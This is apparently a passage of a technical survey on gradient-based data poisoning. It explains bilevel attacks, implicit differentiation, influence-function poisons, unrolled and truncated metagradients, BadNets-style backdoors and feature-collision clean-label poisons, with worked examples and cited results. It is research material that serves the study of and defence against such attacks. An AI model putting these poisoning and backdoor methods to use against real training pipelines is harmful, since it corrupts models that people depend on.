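# Gradient-based data poisoning: choosing training examples by differentiating through training

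## Background: attacking a model through its training data

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of the examples that a victim will use to train a machine learning model, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, the model might label one particular photograph of a parrot as a dog but handle every other photograph normally. Some poisoning is crude, such as attaching wrong labels to examples. In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker calculates how a small change to a training example would change the trained model, and uses that derivative to decide which changes to make.

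Attackers can poison training data because the people who build large datasets seldom check them by hand. An outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for scrapers to collect, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), or send them directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another route. Web-scale image datasets still link to addresses that have lapsed, and researchers showed that they could put poisoned images there at low cost.

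### Training, and two kinds of gradient

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, which are written together as $\theta$. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the loss $L(x, y; \theta)$ measures how badly the network does at assigning $y$ to $x$. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training set small. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch $B_t$ of examples at each step and moves the weights a little way downhill:

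$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(B_t; \theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the step. Backpropagation computes all the slopes at once by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network forwards.

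Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of $x$, with the weights held fixed. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, measures how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Ordinary training does not use this gradient, but attacks on finished models depend on it.

The update rule also depends on the examples in $B_t$, so changing one pixel of one example slightly changes $\theta_{t+1}$ and, in general, all later weights. A poisoner can influence the model only through this dependence.

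How much of the network changes during training depends on the victim's starting point. Training from scratch starts with random weights and learns all of them from the data. Fine-tuning starts with an already trained network, often a public one, and adapts it with a smaller dataset. In the simplest version, the victim freezes most of the network and trains only a small classifier on top. The frozen part is a fixed feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features. A poisoner with the same extractor can compute a poison's features exactly. If the victim trains from scratch, the poisoner has no fixed extractor to use, because the features form during training.

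### Adversarial examples: the weights stay fixed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered at test time, usually by very little, so that a finished model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

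Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The proposed explanation for why such a small change suffices is that its effects add up across the input's many dimensions. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

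A stronger attack repeats the step and keeps the result within bounds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this projected gradient step as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^k + \gamma \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use (commonly, no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$), and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step overshoots. To attack towards one chosen wrong label, the attacker puts that label in the loss and steps downhill instead. The method turns out to be dependable: Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly.

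In both formulas $\theta$ is a constant, so each step takes one forward and one backward pass through an existing model. But a poisoning attack changes $\theta$, and most of the difficulty comes from that.

### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to give a target image $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. The parrot above is the illustration that Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) use in *MetaPoison*, and their notation has the advantage of being short. Let $X_c$ be the clean training images, $X_p$ the poisons, and $Y$ the labels of both. The attacker solves

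$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta^*(X_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p, Y; \theta)$$

with $\mathcal{C}$ standing for the set of poisons that the attacker may use. The first expression is the adversarial loss, the quantity that the attacker wants low after training. The second is the victim's ordinary training. An optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another one is a bilevel problem. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, trace the idea to economics, where a leader moves first and a follower then does the best it can in response. Here the follower has no idea that there is a leader.

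To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker has to differentiate the adversarial loss with respect to $X_p$. The poisons do not appear in that loss directly, since the target image is not one of them and nobody alters it. They enter only through $\theta^*$, so the chain rule leaves a single term:

$$\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}} = \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{dX_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta^*)$$

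General treatments of bilevel problems, such as those of Liao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, include a second, direct term, which is zero here. The right-hand factor is easy to compute because it is an ordinary gradient with respect to the weights, requiring only one backward pass through the trained model. The left-hand factor measures how the outcome of an entire training run changes with each pixel of each poison.

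A toy model illustrates the two factors. Suppose the model is a single weight $\theta$, the training examples are numbers, and the loss on an example $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Training then returns the average of the examples, $\theta^*$. With $N$ clean numbers and one poison $x_p$, the derivative $d\theta^*/dx_p$ is $1/(N+1)$. If the attacker wants the trained weight to be $a$ and uses the adversarial loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, the gradient with respect to the poison is the product $(\theta^* - a)/(N+1)$. A single poison therefore has little effect when $N$ is large. For example, if 99 clean numbers average 0, the poison must be 100 to move the trained weight to 1. An attacker limited to smaller changes has to alter more examples.

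No such formula exists for a network, and the derivative is also much larger. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small colour training images, each made of 3,072 numbers. For 500 poisons and a network of a million weights, $d\theta^*/dX_p$ would have about 1.5 trillion entries. The attacker needs only this matrix's product with one vector, not the full matrix, but computing that product means accounting for everything that training does with the poisons. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), an attack on agents that learn from recorded experience, still describes this derivative as the primary difficulty.

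The notation $\theta^*(X_p)$ is also somewhat loose, because a dataset doesn't fully determine a network. The training loss generally has many minima, the victim usually stops training before reaching any of them, and a different random start gives different weights. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) define the model as whatever the training program returns, rather than as a minimum of the loss. The program is a chain of updates $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$, where the state $s_t$ holds the weights and any running quantities the optimiser keeps, and $z$ is the part of the set-up one wants to vary, such as the training data. The gradient of the final model's behaviour with respect to $z$ is called the metagradient, or in many papers the hypergradient.

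### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they can change, and what they are trying to achieve. Poisoning papers differ on all three, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threat model.

The relevant knowledge includes the clean training data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the training settings, the initial weights and the order in which examples arrive. A white-box attacker knows all of this. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, defend that assumption as a worst case for testing defences, but grant that it is not always realistic. It is especially strong for initial weights and data order, because a victim who trains from scratch draws both at random, and even someone who knows the victim's code and data can't know them in advance. An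 attacker without access to the victim's model trains a surrogate model, computes the poisons on that, and relies on them also working on the victim's model. Fine-tuning makes this easier because, as Goldblum and colleagues observe, many victims start from the same few public networks, so the attacker may already have a copy of the starting point.

Researchers disagree on what to call attacks with partial knowledge. Zhao and colleagues call them grey-box, whereas Cinà and colleagues call them black-box if the attacker has partial knowledge and a surrogate. It is therefore safer to check what the attacker in a given experiment actually had. Papers often omit whether the attacker knew the exact test image in advance. Some attacks depend on this, and poisons made for one photograph of a stop sign may not work on another photograph of the same sign.

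An attacker may be able to change labels, inputs or both. A clean-label poison is an altered training example whose label still looks correct to a human, such as an ordinary-looking picture of a dog labelled "dog". The attacker can change only the pixels, and only within a small limit called the perturbation bound. Huang and colleagues allow each pixel value to move by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, plus a small shift of colour, and enforce both limits with the same kind of projection used to make adversarial examples. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% as small, though 10% of a web-scale dataset is a lot of data. They object to a group of attacks that perturb a large fraction of the training data, since few real attackers could access that much of it.

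### Targeted attacks, availability attacks and backdoors

The bilevel problem above describes a targeted attack, which changes the output on chosen inputs and should leave the rest alone. Some versions add a term for accuracy on clean data, to make sure that the victim notices nothing. An availability attack lowers accuracy in general. Its adversarial loss is the negative of the loss on clean held-out data, so that minimising it means making the model as bad as possible. (Other names for it are indiscriminate and untargeted poisoning.)

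A targeted attack conflicts less with the victim's goal than an availability attack does. In an availability attack, the victim minimises a loss on the training set while the attacker tries to maximise nearly the same loss on fresh data from the same source. Cinà and colleagues give this conflict as one reason the problem is hard to solve. Many weight settings fit the training data well and also misclassify a single target, such as one parrot, so a targeted attacker's poisons only have to steer training towards one of those settings.

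A backdoor attack also needs a trigger in the test input. In BadNets, an early version, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The model learns to associate the pattern with that class, so it behaves normally on clean images but predicts the attacker's class whenever the pattern appears. BadNets doesn't require gradients to create the poisons, but an attacker can also compute backdoor poisons by solving a bilevel problem with an adversarial loss that includes inputs carrying the trigger.

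| Attack | Changed before training | Changed at test time | Where the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Nothing | The input | On that input |
| Targeted poisoning | Some training examples | Nothing | On chosen inputs |
| Availability poisoning | Some training examples | Nothing | On inputs in general |
| Backdoor | Some training examples | The input, by adding the trigger | On any input with the trigger |

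Usage varies here too. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, contrasts untargeted poisoning with "targeted backdoor poisoning", which seems to imply that every targeted attack needs a trigger. The 2023 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists targeted and backdoor poisoning separately. The distinction is useful because a backdoor attacker must be able to get the trigger into the test input, while a targeted poisoner doesn't have to do anything more once the victim has collected the data.

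### Getting the derivative

Some methods avoid computing $d\theta^*/dX_p$. Liao and colleagues describe a family that recasts the bilevel problem as a single constrained optimisation, though they consider its practical scalability unclear. Most work on gradient-based poisoning uses this derivative or an approximation to it, obtained in one of three main ways. Implicit differentiation uses the fact that the training gradient is zero at an optimum to solve for how the optimum shifts when a poison changes, without tracking the path training took. Full unrolling writes out the whole training run as a chain of update steps and backpropagates through all of them. Truncated unrolling backpropagates through only the next few steps, which takes far less computation but biases the derivative because it omits the poison's later effects on training.

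## 2012 to 2019: differentiating through training in small models

Gradient-based poisoning started with support vector machines (SVMs), which were standard classifiers for many tasks before deep networks displaced them. An SVM separates two classes of examples with a boundary, which in the simplest case is straight. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin on either side, with a penalty for each example that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. Most examples lie on the correct side and well clear of the margin, and deleting one of them would not change the boundary. The examples that determine the boundary are those on the edge of the margin or past it, which are called support vectors.

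*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) added a single example with a fixed label to the training set and adjusted its pixels to raise the SVM's loss on held-out data, which makes it an availability attack. The derivative comes from the equations that hold at the SVM's optimum, one of which requires margin support vectors to lie exactly on the edge of the margin. If the poison moves very slightly, the trained solution has to shift so that the equations still hold. Differentiating them gives a linear system whose solution is the exact rate at which the SVM changes as the poison moves.

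The solution is valid only while no example changes its role, for instance by becoming a support vector. Biggio and colleagues therefore moved the poison in small fixed steps. After each step they recomputed the SVM, starting from the solution for the clean training data to save time.

They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0), with 100 training images and an attacker who knew all of them. Each poison began as a copy of a digit from one class with the label of the other. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, while flipping the label without changing the pixels had a much smaller effect. Results varied widely across repeated runs, which they attributed to the small samples. The changes to the images were easy to see. For example, the bottom of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

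### The implicit formula

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, applied the idea to a broader family of models and demonstrated it on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. They wrote the attack as a bilevel problem and used the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions of the victim's training, which are the equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. If the weights are unconstrained, the only condition is that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the optimum.

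The metagradient follows in two lines. Let $L(\theta, x)$ be the total training loss when the poison has the value $x$, and let $\theta^*(x)$ be the weights that minimise it. Then

$$\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta^*(x), x\big) = 0$$

for every $x$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $x$ is zero too. The poison enters that expression both directly and through $\theta^*$, and the chain rule gives

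$$H \, \frac{d\theta^*}{dx} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -H^{-1} \, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta\,\partial x$ measures how far a small change to the poison tilts the training gradient away from zero. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$ converts that tilt into the movement of the weights that brings the gradient back to zero. Where the loss curves steeply, a small movement is enough. Along a flat direction the weights have to travel much further.

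An example with one weight makes this concrete. Suppose the victim fits the line $y = \theta x$ by minimising $\frac{1}{2}\sum(\theta x - y)^2$ over two clean points, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and a poison that starts at $(1,1)$. All three points lie on the line with slope 1, so $\theta^* = 1$. The Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, $1 + 4 + 1 = 6$. The poison contributes $x(\theta x - y)$ to the training gradient, and the derivative of that in $x$ is $2\theta x - y = 1$. The implicit formula therefore gives

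$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -\frac{1}{6}$$

Moving the poison's input from 1 to 1.1 should change the trained weight by about $-0.0167$. Refitting the line gives $6.1/6.21 \approx 0.9823$, a change of $-0.0177$. The two differ slightly because $\theta^*$ is not linear in $x$, so the derivative is exact only at the starting point. An attacker who wants a large change has to take many small steps and recompute the derivative at each one.

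The derivation requires that training ended at a point where the gradient is zero and that $H$ is invertible. If the loss is convex, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and so solves the victim's training problem. If the loss also curves upwards in every direction, as it does when the victim adds a squared penalty on the weights to a convex loss, there is only one such point and $H$ is invertible. The attacker then doesn't need to know the victim's initial weights or the order of the data, because every successful training run ends at the same place. A neural network's loss, however, can have many stationary points, some of which aren't minima, and $H$ may have zero or negative eigenvalues, in which case the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions.

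### Influence functions and an attack with one training image

The size of $H$ is a separate problem. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) found a way to avoid this while working on a different question, which training examples are responsible for a given prediction.

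An influence function is a tool from robust statistics. It estimates how the trained weights would change if one training example $z$ counted for slightly more in the loss. If $\epsilon$ is the additional weight on $z$,

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -\bar{H}^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z; \hat\theta)$$

with $\bar{H}$ the Hessian of the average loss over the $n$ training examples. Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$ estimates the effect of deleting the example, without retraining. Koh and Liang treat a change of the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$ as moving weight from the old example to the altered one. For a small $\delta$ this gives

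$$\Delta\hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} \, \bar{H}^{-1} \, \frac{\partial^2 L(z;\hat\theta)}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \, \delta$$

which is the implicit formula again, with a $1/n$ because the Hessian is now an average. Koh and Liang acknowledge that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the one on SVMs.

The saving comes from the order of multiplication. Since the attacker doesn't need the full matrix $d\hat\theta/dx$, they can first solve $\bar{H}s = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$ for the vector $s$, and then multiply $s$ by the mixed derivative of each candidate poison. One solution serves for all the training examples. To find $s$, iterative methods such as conjugate gradients need only Hessian-vector products, that is, $\bar{H}v$ for various vectors $v$. A program can compute such a product without forming the matrix, because

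$$\bar{H}v = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta + hv) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{h}$$

is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$. Automatic differentiation computes it exactly for about the cost of an ordinary gradient. For large datasets Koh and Liang use a cheaper method. They write the inverse as the series $\bar{H}^{-1} = I + (I - \bar{H}) + (I - \bar{H})^2 + \dots$, scaling the loss so that it converges, and estimate each term from one randomly chosen training example.

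The estimates agreed fairly well with the results of actual retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual effects of deleting an example matched closely. Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, which was tiny even for 2017. The network had not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term to make the Hessian invertible. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

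The attack used photographs of dogs and fish, 900 of each for training, and Inception v3, a large pretrained image network. Every layer but the last was frozen, so training amounted to logistic regression on fixed features. The attack changed the pixels of a training image to raise the loss on one chosen test image, using the same projected gradient steps that produce adversarial examples, and retrained the last layer after each step. The training image kept its correct label.

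The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately, with a new poisoned training set each time. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of them (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. They also targeted 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once, and altering a single training image flipped the predictions on 16 of them.

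The attacker changed only one training image in 1,800, but the set-up made the attack easier. There were only two classes, the attacker knew the target photograph and the whole training set, and the frozen features made the victim's training problem convex. The network also turned a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. The image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that average distance when measured in features. Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity, and Koh and Liang note that a defender might detect the poison by looking at the features.

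Koh and Liang also used an unusual perturbation bound, allowing only changes so small that the poisoned image had the same 8-bit representation as the original. The two images therefore look identical on an ordinary screen. But saving the poisoned image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the changes, so the attacker has to supply the pixel values at higher precision. The experiment shows how sensitive such a model can be to one training example, but it doesn't demonstrate an attack through image files left on the web.

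Koh and Liang observed that ambiguous images, such as one containing both a dog and a fish, were especially effective poisons because the model had a high loss on them. The attack also tended to change the training image in directions along which the other training images varied little. Few other examples constrain the model in those directions, so it overfits to the poison. They expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

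### Unrolling and the problem of memory

Implicit differentiation needs a trained optimum, which large networks rarely reach, but unrolling does not. For gradient descent on the whole training set, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x)$, the derivative obeys

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dx} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dx} \; - \; \alpha \, \frac{\partial^2 L(\theta_t, x)}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

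where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The last term is the new push that the poison gives the weights at this step. The matrix $I - \alpha H_t$ acts on all the earlier pushes. With a suitable learning rate it shrinks them wherever the loss curves upwards, because gradient descent partly corrects earlier displacements.

A program can run this recursion forwards or backwards, and Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the trade-off between the two. Running forwards means carrying the whole matrix $d\theta_t/dx$ along with training. Running backwards is backpropagation: start from the gradient of the adversarial loss at the final weights, and at each earlier step multiply this one vector by $I - \alpha H_t$ and collect that step's contribution to the gradient for the poison. Both multiplications are Hessian-vector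 products or close relatives of them. However, the Hessians depend on the weights that training passed through, so the backward pass needs those weights in reverse order. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, compare how the costs grow for a model with $M$ weights, $N$ adjustable numbers in the poisons and $T$ training steps:

| Method | Additional time grows with | Additional memory grows with |
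|---|---|---|
| Forwards | $N \times T$ | $M \times N$ |
| Backwards, storing every step | $T$ | $M \times T$ |
| Backwards, with checkpoints | $T$, about twice as slow | $M \times \sqrt{T}$ |
| Backwards through the last $K$ steps | $K$ | $M \times K$ |

Each poison image has thousands of adjustable numbers, so the forward method is practical only for the smallest problems. Storing the weights at every step can also be impractical. If the weights fill a gigabyte and training takes tens of thousands of steps, the record fills tens of thousands of gigabytes. Checkpointing means storing the weights only at intervals and repeating short stretches of training to recover the rest.

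Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided storing the weights from every training step by running training in reverse. Their method applies to gradient descent with momentum, in which the weights have a velocity. At each step, the velocity decays by a factor $\gamma$ and gains a contribution from the current gradient, and then the weights move along the velocity. The weights and velocity after a step are enough to undo it. Subtracting the movement gives the earlier weights, and recomputing the gradient there gives the contribution to the velocity. Removing that contribution and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the earlier velocity.

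With exact arithmetic this recovers the whole run. On a real computer it fails badly, because each multiplication by $\gamma$ rounds off the last digits of the velocity, and repeated division by $\gamma$ magnifies the errors exponentially. Maclaurin and colleagues explain that some such loss is unavoidable, since training is meant to bring many starting points to the same optimum, which requires discarding information. They therefore stored only the discarded information, which takes about 0.15 bits per number at each step when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and cuts the memory requirement by a factor of about 200.

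They wanted to tune training settings such as learning rates, but they pointed out that the training data are another setting. To demonstrate this, they started with ten blank images, labelled 0 to 9, and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on those ten images would do well on 10,000 real digits from MNIST. The images gradually came to look like digits. A poisoner could use the same calculation with a harmful objective.

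### Back-gradient poisoning

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) took that step in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They argued that implicit differentiation was unsuitable for neural networks because a victim seldom trains a network precisely enough for the optimality conditions to hold, and the derivative is inaccurate when they don't. Their attack trains a model for a limited number of steps (between 60 and 200 in most of the experiments), works backwards through all of them to get the metagradient, moves one poison along it, and repeats.

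Their algorithm reverses plain gradient descent, which has no velocity, so the reversal is only approximate. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights, which are unknown, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. The two gradients are nearly the same when the learning rate is small. In the line-fitting example with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight 1 unit from the optimum moves to 0.94 units away, and the reversed step returns it to 0.9964. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.4 and returns only to 0.64.

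All the attacks started from copies of training examples with changed labels, so none were clean-label. On a spam email dataset and a ransomware dataset, the victims trained on 100 examples and the attacker added up to 20 poisons. When poisons made up 15% of the spam training data, they raised the error rate to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and as much as 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

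A poison budget under 6% nearly doubled the overall error of a logistic regression model trained on 1,000 images to recognize the ten digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues also ran a more specific attack to make the model read 8s as 3s. With a budget under 4%, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while error rates on the other digits rose little.

The main result for deep learning was negative. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimised ten poisons through every layer of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The error rate barely rose, and the increase wasn't significant. Under the same conditions, poisons raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, whereas random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poisons made for logistic regression had no effect on the network. The researchers cautiously concluded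 that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least in this simple case and with a poisoning budget under 1%.

That reading may be right, but one failed attack doesn't show that others would fail. The poisons for the network looked identical to the images they started from, apart from their wrong labels, so the optimisation may have hardly changed them. A network can also fit ten unusual examples without changing its behaviour elsewhere, which makes an availability attack a hard test. Koh and Liang had targeted single test images, with fixed features, and succeeded with a much smaller budget. The two papers differ in the attacker's goal, the victim's training and the quality of the derivative, so together they can't settle how vulnerable networks are.

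### What a short unroll leaves out

Since the cost of unrolling grows with the number of steps, an attacker may prefer to backpropagate through only a few. The line-fitting example shows how much accuracy this costs. Start the victim's training at $\theta = 1$, which is already the optimum, and use a learning rate of 0.1. The weight stays where it is, so the Hessian and the mixed derivative keep their values of 6 and 1. At each step the recursion multiplies the previous derivative by $1 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0.4$ and subtracts 0.1:

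| Steps unrolled | Derivative, learning rate 0.1 | Share of exact value | Derivative, learning rate 0.01 | Share of exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 60% | −0.01 | 6% |
| 2 | −0.14 | 84% | −0.0194 | 12% |
| 3 | −0.156 | 94% | −0.0282 | 17% |
| No limit | −0.1667 | 100% | −0.1667 | 100% |

With enough steps, unrolling converges to the implicit answer of $-1/6$. After $K$ steps it has recovered a share $1 - (1 - \alpha H)^K$ of that answer. Two steps recover 84% at a learning rate of 0.1 but only 12% at 0.01, where reaching 84% takes about 30 steps. The accuracy of a truncated derivative therefore depends on the learning rate and the curvature as well as the number of steps.

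Shaban and colleagues proved the general version. They complete the training run and then backpropagate through only its last $K$ steps. If the training loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least $\mu$, and the learning rate is no larger than one divided by the highest curvature, then the error in the gradient is at most

$$\frac{(1 - \alpha\mu)^K}{\alpha\mu} \; \big\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\big\| \; B$$

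where $B$ is the largest push that the poison gives in any of the omitted steps. The error shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. They also showed how the method relates to implicit differentiation. Near the optimum, truncated unrolling keeps the first $K$ terms of a series for $H^{-1}$, essentially the series that Koh and Liang estimate by sampling. An attacker who has reached the optimum would do better to solve for the inverse with conjugate gradients. If the highest curvature is 1,000 times the lowest, truncated unrolling needs around 1,000 steps to reduce the error by a factor of about 2.7, and conjugate gradients need around 32.

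The bound is much weaker for a network. If the loss is convex only around the last few weights that training passed through, the bound includes a factor that doubles with every omitted step, so it guarantees almost nothing for a long run.

Truncation affects some weight directions more than others because the curvature differs between them. Suppose a steep direction has curvature 6, a flat one has curvature 0.006, and a change to the poison shifts the training gradient by one unit along each. Full training moves the weights 1,000 times as far along the flat direction, because the implicit formula divides by the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, two-step unrolling gives shifts of 0.14 along the steep direction and 0.2 along the flat one, which are 84% and about 0.1% of the fully trained shifts. A larger learning rate would help the flat direction but soon makes training unstable along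 the steep one. The attacker's gradient is therefore too small and also points the wrong way, since it omits most of the effect along the directions where the poison can move the weights furthest. Koh and Liang's successful poisons worked along such flat directions, where the other training images did little to constrain the weights.

But a victim who trains for a limited time also stops before converging along the flat direction. After 100 steps, the shift in this example would reach only about 6% of its final value, so the implicit formula would overestimate it by a factor of 17. The right unroll length therefore depends on how long the victim trains.

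Shaban and colleagues found that short unrolls could work nearly as well as full ones. In one task, which was close to poisoning in reverse, they corrupted half of the labels in a set of 5,000 MNIST digits and learned a weight for each training example to lower the loss on clean validation data. Training took 100 steps. Backpropagating through all of them gave a test accuracy of 88.33%, through the last five 88.05%, and through only the last one 87.50%. The five-step version ran about twice as fast as the full one. This was a favourable case because the model was linear and its loss included a penalty that guaranteed curvature in every direction. In a test with a deeper network, the error of the truncated gradient fell exponentially with the number of steps backpropagated through when the loss included such a penalty, but not without it.

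An inaccurate gradient can still be useful if it points roughly downhill. Shaban and colleagues proved that even one step of backpropagation gives such a gradient under certain conditions. One condition holds for the targeted attack in this report, because the poisons affect the adversarial loss only through the weights. A condition that is harder to meet is that the adjustable numbers must be able to push the weights in every direction, which requires at least as many adjustable numbers as weights. A single small image has about 3,000 numbers, too few for a network with a million weights. In one of their experiments on linear image classifiers, the one-step gradient sometimes pointed uphill.

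### Short horizons and exploding gradients

Shaban and colleagues ran training to the end and truncated only the backpropagation. Training for just a few steps and then evaluating the result takes even less compute, but it changes the objective as well as the derivative. They compared the two approaches on a task in which a network learns new handwritten characters from one example each. Training for a single step gave 96.6% accuracy, while training for 50 steps and backpropagating through only the last one gave 97.7%.

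In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied the problem for learning rates. They chose learning rates using gradients through short stretches of training, and found that the resulting values were too small by several orders of magnitude, even when the stretches were 100 steps long. To explain this, they analysed a simple loss that is steep in some directions and flat in others, with noisy gradients. A small learning rate damps the noise along the steep directions, so the loss falls immediately. A larger one makes more progress along the flat directions, but this benefit appears much later. The bias disappeared from their model when they removed the noise or made the curvature equal in all directions.

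This evidence is about learning rates, so it applies to poisons only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for an attacker who scores poisons by the adversarial loss a few steps later, because this favours poisons that work quickly, and the victim may train for thousands of steps afterwards. *MetaPoison*, by Huang and colleagues, unrolls two steps of training against deep networks and is subject to the same problem.

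In long unrolls, by contrast, the gradient can explode. Raising the learning rate in the line-fitting example to 0.5 changes the factor that carries earlier pushes forward to $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$. The derivative after successive steps is then $-0.5$, $0.5$, $-1.5$, $2.5$ and $-5.5$. It changes sign and roughly doubles each time, although the weight never moves and the true answer is still $-1/6$. In a network, the gradient can explode even with a small learning rate, because the loss curves downwards in some directions. With a curvature of $-1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 1.1, and an early push grows by a factor of 117 over 50 steps.

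Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for only 50 steps. At high learning rates, the final loss changed so erratically with the learning rate that its gradient, though correctly computed, gave no useful information about the broader trend. To avoid this, they started with low learning rates and stopped optimising when the metagradient began to grow. A poisoner has less freedom to do this because the victim chooses the learning rate, and poisons computed for a lower rate may not work at the one the victim uses.

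## 2018 to 2020: unrolling two training steps in deep networks

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method called feature collision, which became the usual way to make clean-label poisons for deep networks. It avoids the derivative of training altogether. The attacker chooses a target image $t$ and a base image $b$, which comes from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. They then adjust the pixels of the base image until its features resemble the target's:

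$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the features the network passes to its last layer, and $\beta$ controls how closely the poison $p$ must resemble the base image. The network's weights stay fixed while the attacker optimizes $p$, so the attacker needs only gradients with respect to the input, as when making adversarial examples.

The method suits a victim who freezes the feature extractor and trains only a linear classifier on top. Such a classifier scores an image by multiplying its features by a list of weights $w$, so the scores of the poison and the target can't differ by much:

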